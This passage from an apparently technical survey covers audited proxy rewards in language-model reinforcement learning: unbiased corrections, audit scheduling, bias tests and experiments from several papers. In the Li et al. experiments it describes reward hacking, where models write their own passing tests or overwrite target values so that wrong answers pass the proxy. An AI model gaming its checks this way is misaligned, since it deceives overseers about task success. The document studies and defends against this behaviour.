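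However, a correct output that the proxy rejected would then get a reward of 128 when an audit finds it. The largest possible correction depends on the lowest audit probability, so both that probability and the average audit rate must stay within the run's limits.

Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, studied the minimum rate of human comparisons for a platform that ranks chatbots using both people and an AI judge. They proved that if the chance of a human comparing some pair falls toward zero, no regular estimator (one that behaves stably under small changes in the data) of that pair's win rate can keep the usual error of about 1/√T after T rounds. Even an accurate judge does not remove this limit, because human preferences are noisy.

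A better judge allows a lower floor. Sargent and colleagues lower it until the worst-case variance with the judge equals that of the original floor without one. In synthetic experiments, this reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%. By the same reasoning, auditing the corrected proxy in the running example at a rate of 1/275 gives the same audit noise as auditing the verdict-only reward at 1/32. But the proxy's corrections would then be −275, so in training the limit on step size would usually keep the rate from going that low.

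Nomand and colleagues measured how setting a minimum probability of finishing a response affects the effective sample size, which is 1 when all weights are equal and falls when a few are much larger than the rest.

| Floor | Effective sample size | Gradient's mean squared error | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.162 | 55.1% |
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.145 | 56.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.159 | 54.8% |

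The paper gives the standard floor as 0.05 in one place and 0.08 in another. A higher floor makes the weights more even but leaves less of the budget for the most useful responses.

### Recording the probability before the verdict

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) states the conditions under which people can audit some of an AI agent's episodes with higher probability than others. An episode's audit probability may depend on anything known beforehand, including the proxy's score, but the evaluator must fix it before auditing and keep it above a floor. If the audit draws are also independent, the corrected average is exactly unbiased for that set of episodes. The evaluator can also audit in two waves, using the first wave's results to set the second wave's probabilities. Similarly, the training code can set each step's probabilities from the audits of earlier steps.

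Using current verdicts to choose further audits can bias the reward. Suppose four responses in a group use the same trick, each has a 1/32 chance of an audit, and experts who catch one check the rest of the group. Each of the four then has a 12% chance of being checked, because a catch on any of them is enough. If the code still multiplies each audit's correction by 32, the average reward for these errors is −2.8 instead of 0. The simplest remedy is to use the follow-up checks to investigate the trick and leave them out of the reward.

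Nomand and colleagues derive the bias that results from using the wrong audit probability. If the true probability is π and the code uses π̂, the average correction is π/π̂ times its proper size, so an accepted error earns 1 − π/π̂ on average, as in the earlier case of missed deadlines. If experts always skip the longest outputs, the average audit rate can look almost normal while errors in those outputs go uncorrected. The training code should therefore log the audit probability when it draws outputs for audit, and the developer should check how many assigned audits of each kind are completed.

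### PAIR's inclusion reweighting

PAIR, a method from Nomand and colleagues, finishes only some responses. It saves computation on generation rather than expert time, but it is a complete example of unequal sampling inside a training run.

1. The policy writes the first 256 tokens of each of 16 responses.
2. Two small networks predict whether each response will be correct and how many more tokens it needs.
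3. An optimizer chooses the probability of finishing each response, subject to a floor and an expected token budget. It favors responses likely to differ in correctness from the others, since two responses with the same reward contribute nothing when compared.
4. The code records the probabilities, draws at random and finishes the selected responses.
5. For each finished pair i and j, it computes ½(rᵢ − rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ), where r is the reward and s the score vector, and divides by the probability of finishing both.

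The result, averaged over the draws, equals the leave-one-out gradient from all 16 responses, provided the code does not clip or divide by the group's standard deviation.

Keeping the adaptive selection but leaving out the weights raised the bias from 0.0019 to 0.0227 and lowered the mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.050. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the unweighted version's error was 0.218, so it is unclear whether leaving out the weights reduces noise. It did make training worse, lowering average accuracy from 49.2% to 47.1% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The full method used about half as many tokens as GRPO, which reached 45.0%.

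### CARE's selection rule

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which prompts deserve a true answer when the proxy is the majority vote of the model's own responses. They measure the value of a label by the corrective advantage gap, the Euclidean distance between the group's normalized advantages under the true answer and under the majority answer. Computing the gap requires the true answer, so their method, CARE, predicts it:

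1. One classifier estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the most reliable prompts, trains on their majority answers and multiplies their advantages by the estimated chance.
2. For the remaining prompts, a second classifier predicts how many of the responses outside the majority are correct, which determines the gap. CARE buys true answers for the prompts with the largest predicted gaps.
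3. It drops the rest from the update.

With true answers for 20% of prompts, CARE came close to full labelling on six mathematics benchmarks for two of three model sizes.

| Average accuracy, % | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% true answers, random prompts | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% true answers, largest actual gaps | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% true answers | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
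| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the answers.

CARE does not preserve the expectation. It selects prompts by rank rather than at random, applies no inverse weights and gives the dropped prompts no chance of a label. The random selection it beat did not use inverse-probability scaling either, so CARE's lead is not evidence against scaling. Random selection replaced the majority answer on a fifth of prompts and trained on the majority answer for the rest, so a wrong majority kept 80% of its influence on average. Dropping doubtful prompts also seems to matter a great deal, since CARE beat even selection by actual gaps, which kept the wrong majority answers on the prompts it did not select.

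Under the group-level advantage correction, a group's total audit noise is the squared gap times (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability of auditing the group. A developer could therefore set q in proportion to the predicted gap divided by the square root of the number of audits the group needs, add a floor, and divide the correction by q to keep it unbiased. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how many audits good predictions could avoid. In one Countdown-Code run, selecting groups by their actual gaps removed accepted errors with 648 audits, compared with 1,403 for low-pass budgeted audits, mainly because it skipped groups with no gap. This selection isn't a usable method, because finding the actual gaps required the expert reward for every accepted output, but it indicates the limit of what prediction could achieve.

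### Many accepted responses first, or few

Two research teams gave opposite advice in October 2026 on which groups of responses to audit first. Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, who proposed the group-level advantage correction, favor groups with more accepted responses, because auditing those first reduces the variance of the estimate. Li and colleagues favor groups with fewer accepted responses, because each audit then removes more of the push toward errors.

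A simple case shows how both can be right. Suppose groups have 16 responses, each accepted response has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the code normalizes advantages.

| Accepted responses | Advantage of an uncaught error | Expected squared gap per group | Expected squared gap per accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.56 | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 2.7 | 0.34 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 7.1 | 0.51 |

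Low-pass budgeted audits start with the groups that have the fewest acceptances, because an error there has a large advantage and catching it removes a strong push toward repeating it. Li and colleagues proved that this order leaves the least total advantage on errors among methods that audit whole groups, choose them only by the number of accepted responses and give every caught error the same reward. The proof assumes that an audit's value does not rise with the number of acceptances, which may stop being true once a trick has spread. In LeetCode runs where a caught error earned only the reward of an ordinary failure, the share of errors that were in groups with at least 12 acceptances rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the groups with the fewest acceptances contained no more errors than randomly chosen groups.

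The variance argument for choosing which groups to audit depends on how much expert time an audit takes. A group with many acceptances has more possible errors, so leaving it unaudited adds more noise. If checking a group takes the same time however many responses the proxy accepted, these groups should come first. If the expert reads only the accepted responses, a group with 14 acceptances takes seven times as long as one with 2, and in this example auditing the smaller group reduces noise more per response read.

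Li and colleagues' own measurements also suggest auditing groups with few acceptances first. They chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of the group-level correction, using 1,000 Countdown-Code groups in which they had checked every accepted response. The resulting probabilities fell as the number of acceptances in a group rose, with a minimum of 0.1. In a single training run, using these probabilities recovered most of the accuracy that the correction had lost with equal probabilities.

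The update can stay unbiased under either preference if the preference only changes the audit probabilities. Low-pass budgeted audits are biased because they can leave groups with many acceptances no chance of an audit and do not scale the corrections. To keep the update unbiased, a developer can use earlier audits to estimate the gaps separately for each number of acceptances, then use those estimates to choose which groups to audit with higher probability.

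## Testing whether a training pipeline is still unbiased

A developer can find most biases before a run begins by drawing the audits thousands of times on one stored batch and comparing the average update with the full-audit update. In the running example, about 2,100 draws are enough to detect that a tenth of the correction is missing. In a second test, the developer trains on rewards that contain no information. Logs kept during the run help the developer find the problems that neither test can detect.

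### Redrawing the audits on a frozen batch

1. Save a policy, its optimizer state and one batch of outputs, preferably from partway through an earlier run so that the batch contains accepted errors.
2. Get a verdict on every output in the batch.
3. Compute the update with all the verdicts and the update with none.
4. Draw random audits, compute the update, restore the saved state, and repeat.
5. Average the results after each stage (advantage, raw gradient, clipped gradient, optimizer step) and compare them with full auditing at the same stage.

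The test checks the code's arithmetic, not the expert's judgement, so the verdicts can come from a cheaper substitute, such as another AI judge or a larger set of unit tests. Invented verdicts also work if the outputs labelled as errors resemble each other as real errors would. If a developer labels 13 accepted outputs as errors at random, their score vectors will mostly point in unrelated directions. Outputs that use the same real trick push the same parameters every time, and gradient clipping and Adam treat these repeated pushes differently from unrelated ones.

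On the first update from a batch, a new draw changes only the advantages, so the code can compute each response's score vector once and reuse it. Storing 256 full gradients of a large model takes a lot of memory, but storing only the entries for a fixed block of parameters is usually enough. Gradient clipping depends on the length of the whole gradient, which the code can compute from the dot products of the full score vectors, since ‖G‖² = Σ AᵢAⱼ(sᵢ·sⱼ). Running a few draws through the unmodified trainer should confirm that the shortcut gives the same result.

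Nomand and colleagues used a test of this kind to measure the biases reported earlier, replaying each sampling design 50,000 times on stored responses. Even an unbiased design's average will miss the target slightly after that many draws. With a mean squared error of 0.145 per draw, this chance error should be about √(0.145/50,000), or 0.0017. The measured bias of 0.0019 for their method is therefore consistent with zero, but the version without weights had a bias of 0.0227, about 13 times that chance error.

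### Comparing corrections, not whole updates

The cosine between the average update and the full-audit update is a poor test by itself, because it can be close to 1 even when the updates are biased. In the running example, the proxy and the expert agree on 243 of 256 outputs. If the score vectors are roughly orthogonal and equally long, the gradient with no audits has a cosine of about 0.90 with the full-audit gradient. A pipeline that loses a tenth of every correction would have a cosine of 0.999.

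Subtracting the no-audit update from both sides makes the test much more sensitive. Let D be the full-audit update minus the no-audit update, and let D̄ be the average redrawn update minus the no-audit update. Then

surviving share = (D̄·D)/(D·D).

The share is 1 if the pipeline is unbiased and 0 if the audits have no average effect. A share above 1 means the code overcorrects. A biased pipeline can have a share of 1 if D̄ has an extra component in some other direction, so the developer should also check the cosine between D̄ and D and their lengths.

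Noise distorts both the length of D̄ and its cosine with D. With orthogonal score vectors, 100 draws from an unbiased pipeline would give a D̄ that is 14% too long and has a cosine of 0.87 with D. To remove this effect, the code can average two halves of the draws separately and use the dot product of the two averages as the squared length of D̄. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

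### How many redraws a 10% bias requires

The correction for an accepted error has a mean of −1 and, at p = 1/32, a variance of 31. If a batch has H accepted errors with similar score-vector lengths, the surviving share has a variance of (1 − p)/(pH) per draw. For a shortfall of b to equal three standard errors, the number of draws has to be

R = 9(1 − p)/(pHb²).

| Missing part of the correction | Draws at p = 1/32 | Draws at p = 1/256 |
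|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,146 | 17,654 |
| 25% | 343 | 2,825 |
| 50% | 86 | 706 |

These figures are for the 13 errors in the running example. If the developer treats anything beyond two standard errors as bias, the test detects a shortfall of this size about 84% of the time and gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. At any low audit rate, detecting a 10% bias takes just under 900 catches, so a batch with more errors needs fewer draws. With whole-group audits, H is roughly the number of groups that contain errors.

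### Finding the stage where the bias enters

Most of the faults from earlier sections are so large that 100 draws would reveal them.

| Fault | First stage affected | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards limited to the range −5 to 5 | Advantage | 0.19 |
| Corrections divided by the actual number of audits in each minibatch of 64 | Advantage | 0.87 |
| Group standard-deviation normalization, one error among 8 accepted responses | Advantage | 0.08 |
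| Ratio clip, tokens with a ratio below 0.8 | Raw gradient | 0.03 |
| Ratio clip, tokens with a ratio above 1.2 | Raw gradient | 2.1 |
| Gradient clip at 1, trick controlled by one parameter | Clipped gradient | 0.06 |

Biases carry over from earlier stages to later ones, so the fault is in the first stage where the share differs from 1. Checking only the final update could miss two faults that offset each other, such as the two effects of the ratio clip. Testing that clip requires a policy that has already been updated on the stored batch.

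Adam needs a longer test because a single step from a restored state misses how a catch affects later steps through both the running average of gradients and the denominator. The developer can feed the optimizer several thousand redrawn gradients in a row while holding the model's parameters fixed, then add up the steps it would have taken. Audit noise enlarges Adam's denominators, so the total will be shorter than under full auditing even when its direction is right. It is more useful to check whether the total step raises the log-probability of the 13 errors relative to that of the correct responses. The optimizer should start from a saved state, because Li and colleagues found the first step of a fresh Adam state too noisy to use in a similar comparison.

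Their comparison also shows how a frozen-batch test can mislead. On 8 batches, they measured how far two ways of allocating audits would move the policy toward accepted errors, then tried to trace the difference to particular kinds of response. Every kind appeared to push the policy toward errors, because their training sampler left out the least likely tokens while the score vectors came from the full distribution. Most of this push disappeared when they sampled from the full distribution. Comparing redraws of the same outputs avoids the problem, but breaking down the result by response type does not.

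### The random-reward test

A small bias may affect performance only after hundreds of training steps, and a test on a frozen batch cannot show that effect. The random-reward test trains a model with rewards assigned by coin flip. The expected policy gradient is then zero, so a systematic change in performance must come from the algorithm.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran this test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics dataset. Leave-one-out methods passed it, while PPO and GRPO did not. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another, which could be noise as easily as bias. Their clearer evidence comes from a toy problem with two equally good actions, where GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start and plain REINFORCE did not.

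They were responding to *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with GRPO. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark started at 49.4% and rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly improved little or got worse. The Qwen model often wrote Python code in its answers, although it could not run any, and random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 95%. Without clipping, the gains became unreliable, varying widely between seeds. As a control, Shao and colleagues gave every response a reward of zero, which changed nothing.

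### What the gains mean

Both teams blamed the algorithm but drew different conclusions. Shao and colleagues suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning that the model had learned earlier. Oertell and colleagues attributed the result to side effects of clipping and normalization, which could just as well lower performance. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues named clipping bias as the explanation and wrote that random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

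Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject the clipping explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping removes. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because under random rewards the unclipped part largely averages out over responses and steps, while the effect of clipping can accumulate. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the task. For example, a distilled Llama model went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded at around step 150.

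Memorized test problems may also explain the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without memorized problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper describes the cause of the random-reward gains as unresolved.

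Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. In *Spurious Rewards*, making the Qwen model start its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

A few seeds are not enough for this test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports eight random-reward runs from each of twelve model checkpoints. Scores rose in 28 runs, fell in 59 and stayed the same in 9. At two checkpoints they fell in all eight runs, but even those results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With correct rewards, scores rose in 22 of 24 runs.

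A developer should use many seeds, more than one model family and a benchmark newer than the model. Changes in response diversity are not a reliable sign of bias. Chen and colleagues show that random rewards can change a policy's expected entropy, a measure of this diversity, even without clipping.

### A version of the test for audits

As explained earlier, random rewards can miss the failure of group standard-deviation normalization. To make the test suitable for audits, the proxy can reward a harmless feature that is easy to count, such as a numbered list, while the stand-in for the expert gives every response 0.

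Under full auditing, all the centered advantages would be zero, so the feature's frequency should not change on average. If the feature spreads, the correction is missing some of the proxy reward. The test needs no expert time and covers the whole pipeline, including the optimizer. A run without audits shows how fast the feature spreads when uncorrected. Single runs will still fluctuate, because each catch contributes −32.

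### What to log during training

Both tests use verdicts that always arrive, so they cannot detect experts who skip long outputs or miss deadlines. Logs can reveal these problems, but averages over all outputs hide what happens to the few that matter. In the running example, caught errors make up only 0.16% of outputs. If the ratio clip discarded them all, the overall share of clipped tokens would rise by about 0.16 percentage points. Chen and colleagues put the usual share under GRPO at below 1%, so the rise would be easy to miss.

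The code should therefore log these quantities separately for unaudited outputs, audited outputs whose reward the expert confirmed, and caught errors:

- **Share clipped.** If the code clips caught errors more often than other outputs, it is probably making too many updates per batch or training on stale data.
- **Advantage size.** In a group with one error among 8 accepted responses, the error's centered advantage should be 59 times as large when an audit catches it. If no advantage in groups of 16 ever exceeds 3.75, the code is normalizing after the correction.
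- **Share of the gradient norm.** The code can measure the gradient from the corrections and the gradient from the proxy rewards separately. If gradient clipping is active mainly in steps with a catch, it is shrinking the corrections. If the gradient is many times longer in those steps but the parameters hardly move further, the cause is the optimizer.
- **Response length.** With equal audit probabilities, audited and unaudited outputs should have the same average length. If completed audits are of shorter outputs, experts are probably not finishing the long ones, and the recorded audit probabilities are wrong.

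An increase in length across all outputs can ruin a run even though it does not indicate bias. Li and colleagues judged their runs by accepted errors and correctness on training outputs, neither of which revealed a drift toward longer responses. The drift was visible only in the response lengths and on held-out problems.

The last item to log is the expert reward on a held-out set of prompts. At regular intervals, the current policy answers these prompts and the expert judges the answers. With 200 answers and an approval rate near 45%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The verdicts must never affect the reward, the proxy's weight λ or anything else in training.

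| Proxy reward | Corrected reward in training | Held-out expert reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Falls | Audits find the errors, but a later stage loses the correction, or catches are still too rare |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | Audits miss the errors because they are predictable or incomplete, or the policy has overfitted to the training prompts |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | Noise or instability, not exploitation of the proxy |

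In the first case, repeating the redraw test on a current batch can distinguish the two causes. If the surviving share is still 1 at every stage, the update is unbiased and the run needs more audits. Otherwise, the stage where the share is no longer 1 needs repair.

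## What training runs show about unbiased corrections and noise

An update that is right on average can still train a worse model. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues compared two unbiased corrections with low-pass budgeted audits, which are biased but less noisy. On arithmetic puzzles, both unbiased corrections cut accepted errors to about 2% or less, but the resulting models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the biased method. On programming problems with a smaller audit budget, the biased method failed and an unbiased one worked.

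### Environments and audit designs

In the LeetCode environment, Qwen3-4B writes programs, and the proxy runs either the problem's own tests or a test function supplied in the response. An accepted error is a program that passes the supplied test function but fails the problem's own tests. In Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B has to combine given numbers to reach a target value, and it writes both a solution file and a test file. It usually cheats by replacing the target in the solution file with the value of its own expression. In both environments, an exact automatic check takes the place of the expert.

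Each run lasted 40 steps and started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of the outputs were accepted errors. The budget was 33% of accepted outputs in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. "Late" figures are averages over the last ten steps.

In LeetCode, an accepted response earned 3.5, a well-formed failure 0.5 and a caught error usually −2.5, so the failure reward was midway between the other two. The corresponding Countdown-Code rewards were 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8. The unbiased corrections were also based on these values, so they estimated the rewards from a full audit that would give errors a lower reward than honest failures.

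### Random audits without scaling

With the −2.5 penalty, low-pass audits removed accepted errors from LeetCode within about ten steps in all three seeds, but random audits with the same penalty and budget rule did not. Late in training, accepted errors made up 36% to 52% of outputs with audits of random groups, 46% to 56% with audits of random single responses, and 53% without audits.

The average reward explains why unscaled random audits are too weak. At an audit rate of 0.33, an accepted error earns 0.67 × 3.5 − 0.33 × 2.5, or about 1.5, which is still three times the reward for an honest failure. With this kind of penalty, random audits make errors less profitable than failures only when the audit rate exceeds one half. (The LeetCode runs also normalized advantages, so this is only a rough guide.)

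Auditing low-pass groups applied the same penalty where each caught error changes the update most. It also caught errors more often, in 55% to 63% of audits during the first five steps, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. As the errors disappeared, fewer outputs were accepted and the audit budget shrank, so auditing low-pass groups took about half as many audits in total.

On new LeetCode problems, models trained with random group audits produced accepted errors in 49% to 62% of responses, compared with at most 0.3% after low-pass audits. The share of correct answers hardly differed. A model that has learned the trick adds its own test function to almost every response, including correct ones, and this produces an accepted error only when the program is also wrong. Accuracy on LeetCode is therefore a poor measure of how well an audit method works.

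### The reward for a caught error

Giving caught errors the same reward as ordinary failures worked poorly even when Li and colleagues audited every accepted output. Late in training, accepted errors on LeetCode were 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% in three seeds. With the −2.5 penalty and full audits, there were none in any seed.

If all the accepted responses in a group are errors, giving them the same reward as failures makes every reward equal, so the group has no effect on the update. The −2.5 penalty instead reverses the group's advantages. The exact value may matter less than whether it is below the reward for failure, since a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed errors in one low-pass run.

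An unbiased correction has this same weakness if its target does. In Countdown-Code, when single-response audits were scaled by 1/p, late accepted errors were 14.7% with the reward for failure as the target and 0.8% with a target of −0.8. These are single runs, but they suggest that a developer should check the target before attributing the errors to noise.

### Scaled penalties under normalization

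Adding group standard-deviation normalization to the scaled single-response audits in Countdown-Code raised accepted errors late in training from 0.8% to 19.1%. This fits the earlier derivation, in which normalization caps the penalty for a caught error. However, correctness on training outputs late in training was also higher with normalization, at 42.5% compared with 38.7% without it. Normalization may have reduced harmful noise as well as weakening the correction, but there was only one run with it and one without, which is too few to establish this.

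A LeetCode experiment with normalization and a 40% audit rate used a penalty of −11.5, which is the scaled value for a target of −2.5 (3.5 − 6/0.4 = −11.5). Auditing whole groups did not suppress errors in either seed. Auditing single responses gave late error rates 32 and 39 percentage points lower, but errors still rose to 13.7% in one of the two seeds.

### The accuracy cost in Countdown-Code

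The main comparison used the same target and nearly the same number of audits for each budgeted method. The scaled single-response audits used centered advantages, and the other methods in the table used normalized ones.

| Method | Late accepted errors | Accuracy on new problems, compared with low-pass audits | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass budgeted audits | Below 1% | | About 1,400 |
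| Single-response audits scaled by 1/p | Below 1% | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | 1,225 to 1,355 |
| Group-level advantage correction, equal probabilities | 0.35% to 2.19% | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | 1,429 in one seed |
| Same correction, unequal probabilities (one seed) | 0.27% | 1.2 points lower | 1,498 |
| Full audit | 0.12% in one seed | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher | About 5,000 |

The full audit trained models about as accurate as those from low-pass audits, which shows that the target was sound. The low-pass audits needed only 28% as many verdicts. The correction with equal probabilities had the same average update as the full audit and used about as many audits as the low-pass method, but it lost 8 to 11.5 points.

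The difference in noise is clear in a group whose accepted responses are all errors. Without an audit, an error has an advantage of A, and a full audit changes it to −A. At an audit probability of 0.28, the group-level correction leaves the advantage at A in 72% of draws and changes it to about −6.1A in the other 28%, so the average is −A. Low-pass audits never lower the advantage below −A, but errors in any group they skip keep an advantage of A.

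The unequal probabilities, which favor groups with few accepted responses, raised accuracy by 6.8 points. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is within the margin of error. But Li and colleagues had chosen the probabilities using 5,250 verdicts on a separate set of outputs, more than three times the number used in the run. Nobody has shown how much of the gain would remain if a developer had to learn the probabilities from earlier audits.

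Li and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy came from the randomness of the estimate and the allocation of audits, but say they have not identified which part of the randomness is responsible. Their runs also kept gradient clipping and AdamW, which turn rare large corrections into a biased parameter step. The lost accuracy could therefore come from the noise itself or from the bias that clipping and AdamW create from it. Repeating the comparison with the clipping repairs described earlier would help separate these two causes.

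The evidence is less direct for the single-response version because the comparison doesn't include its target, a full audit with centered advantages. Centering does not seem to be the problem, though. Low-pass audits were more accurate without normalization than with it, and the unnormalized ones beat the scaled single-response audits by 14.0 and 9.4 points on new problems in two seeds.

Long answers explain only part of the gap. The scaled single-response runs left 3.3% to 13.9% of answers unfinished at the length limit, compared with 0.2% to 1.6% for low-pass audits. When Li and colleagues let 1,779 unfinished answers continue to twice the limit, only nine became correct. Among answers in a readable format, low-pass audits still led by 4.5 to 5.9 points. They also led the group-level correction by at least 10 points on readable answers in two of three seeds. In the third seed, 23.4% of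 the group-level correction's answers were unusable, but the rest were more accurate than those from low-pass audits.

On LeetCode, the group-level correction and low-pass audits showed no detectable difference in accuracy on new problems. This is only weak evidence that the noise was harmless there, because accuracy barely changed even when the trick was widespread.

### Smaller budgets

Li and colleagues also varied the LeetCode budget. Low-pass audits worked when they covered 20% of accepted outputs and failed when they covered 10%.

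| Method and budget | Late accepted errors | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass audits, 20% | 0.12% and 0.27% | 2 |
| Low-pass audits, 10% | 40.2% and 45.0% | 2 |
| Low-pass audits with corrections multiplied by 3.1, 10% | 0.04% | 1 |
| Group-level advantage correction, 10% | 0.82% | 1 |

At 10%, the audited groups were too few to outweigh the reward for errors in the other groups. The unbiased correction uses a larger factor to compensate when audits are rarer, and it succeeded with 540 audits, while the low-pass run failed with 801. Multiplying the low-pass corrections by 3.1 also worked, with 456 audits. That method is still biased because some groups have no chance of an audit, but its success suggests that the size of the total correction matters more than its noise at this budget.

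Low-pass audits also depend on starting early. In a LeetCode test that began at step 120 of training instead of step 80, a 20% budget left 31% late accepted errors.

A heavier penalty only delayed the failure. With a penalty of −11.5 at the 10% budget, accepted errors fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, so the run would have looked successful if it had stopped at step 20. Accepted errors then rose to 10.2% by the end of the run. When Li and colleagues continued training with a fresh optimizer, errors reached 44.9% within ten steps.

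None of these experiments used the running example's audit rate of 1/32. For the same difference between proxy and full-audit advantages, the group-level correction's variance at audit rate q is proportional to (1 − q)/q. That ratio is 2.6 at the Countdown-Code rate of 0.28, 9 at a rate of 0.1, and 31 at 1/32. Noise could therefore reduce accuracy much more when audits are very scarce, but so could leaving most groups uncorrected.

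### Predicting whether errors will disappear

Before training, Li and colleagues calculated the average advantage mass on errors at each run's starting checkpoint, using about 1,000 prompts. They predicted that late accepted errors would fall below 2% if this average was negative and would be 10% or more if it was positive. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between the thresholds.

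The sign of the mass is useful for ruling out a design that will probably fail, but its size does not rank designs. A rule that audited parts of groups produced a more negative mass than low-pass audits, but in the test from step 120 it left 47.8% late errors, compared with 31.3% for low-pass audits. The mass also cannot predict the accuracy loss in Countdown-Code, because it averages over audits and so has the same value for the group-level correction and the full audit. Li and colleagues did not compare its predictions with a simple baseline, and the 39 runs come from only two environments and related designs.

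### Choosing how much bias to accept

Low-pass audits accept whatever bias results from their order of auditing. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, instead make the amount of bias a setting that the training code adjusts. Suppose that in one step, experts judge n outputs and N others have only proxy rewards. The code computes three average gradients: E from the expert rewards on the n judged outputs, P from the proxy rewards on the same outputs, and Q from the proxy rewards on the N others. The estimate is

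ĝ = P + a(E − P) + b(Q − P).

The two proxy gradients P and Q have the same expected value, so b affects only the noise. The setting a determines how much of the expert's correction the code applies. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed b when a = 1, and it uses the proxy alone when a = 0 and b = 1. The bias is (1 − a)B, where B is the expected proxy gradient minus the expected expert gradient. An accepted error with a proxy reward of 1 and an expert reward of 0 therefore earns 1 − a on average.

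The expected squared error of the estimate is

(1 − a)²‖B‖² + [(1 − a − b)²σ_P² + a²σ_E² + 2a(1 − a − b)C]/n + b²σ_P²/N.

Here σ_E² and σ_P² are the variances of a single output's expert and proxy gradients, and C is their covariance. The first term is the squared bias, and the remaining terms are the variance.

With a = 1, no choice of b can bring the variance below S/n, where S = σ_E² − C²/σ_P². S measures the variation in the expert gradient that a rescaled proxy gradient cannot predict. This limit does not depend on N, so only more audits or a better proxy can lower it, not more unaudited outputs.

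If N is very large, the value of a with the lowest squared error is

a* = ‖B‖²/(‖B‖² + S/n).

The correction should be strong when the proxy's bias is large compared with the noise, and weak when it is small. The same formula applies to estimating the average reward in the running example. The proxy overstates the average by 13/256, or about 0.05, while an unbiased estimate from eight audits has a standard error of about 0.08. For a single step, relying mostly on the proxy is therefore more accurate, and a* is about 0.31, so accepted errors would keep 69% of their proxy reward.

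In the later batch with 108 accepted errors, a* rises to about 0.96 and an accepted error earns only 0.04. The rule becomes strict only once errors are common, so the policy can still benefit from them while they are rare.

### How the adaptive rule works

Neither B nor S is known in advance, so Frankel and colleagues developed two ways to set a and b. In preference training, the code adjusts both after each step to reduce an estimate of the squared error. It splits the human-labelled examples into two halves and compares their gradients, which avoids counting the noise within one half as bias. The code fixes a and b for each step before that step's data arrive.

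For GRPO, where the policy generates new data at every step, the code estimates the bias and variances from the current labelled groups and uses them to compute a*. Like the group-level advantage correction, it normalizes advantages separately under the expert and proxy rewards before mixing the gradients.

In the GRPO version, the current verdicts influence their own weight. Frankel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the previous step's verdicts to set a and b. The problem would be severe when audits are rare. Suppose a developer applied the rule to single outputs in the running example and split the 8 audits into two halves. The audits would catch an accepted error in about a third of steps, but in roughly nine out of ten of those steps, all the catches would fall in one half. The other half would then show no difference between proxy and expert, so the estimated squared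 bias would be zero, and the rule would set a to 0 and discard the verdict that found the error. Averaging the estimates over many earlier steps would be safer.

### Results of ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues compared their method, ABC-Align, with PP-SSL, an unbiased method that fixes a at 1 and adjusts b. They first trained the output layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model on human preference pairs, using human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs. They simulated an imperfect proxy by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the remaining labels. ABC-Align was the most accurate in every setting. With 1% human labels and 20% flipped labels, it reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on human labels alone.

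Random flips are an easy test for a biased method because they don't favor any kind of response. A second experiment used other reward models as proxies. These models' mistakes can depend on length or formatting. Human labels covered 5% of pairs.

| Proxy's agreement with humans | Human labels only | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 70% | 73% |
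| 50% | 66% | 66% | 71% |

In the last row, ABC-Align gained 5 points over human labels alone, even though its proxy agreed with humans only half the time on two-way choices. This is puzzling because training on such a proxy should give the model nothing useful to learn. Some of ABC-Align's advantage may therefore come from another source, such as smaller or smoother updates, and the same may be true in the other rows.

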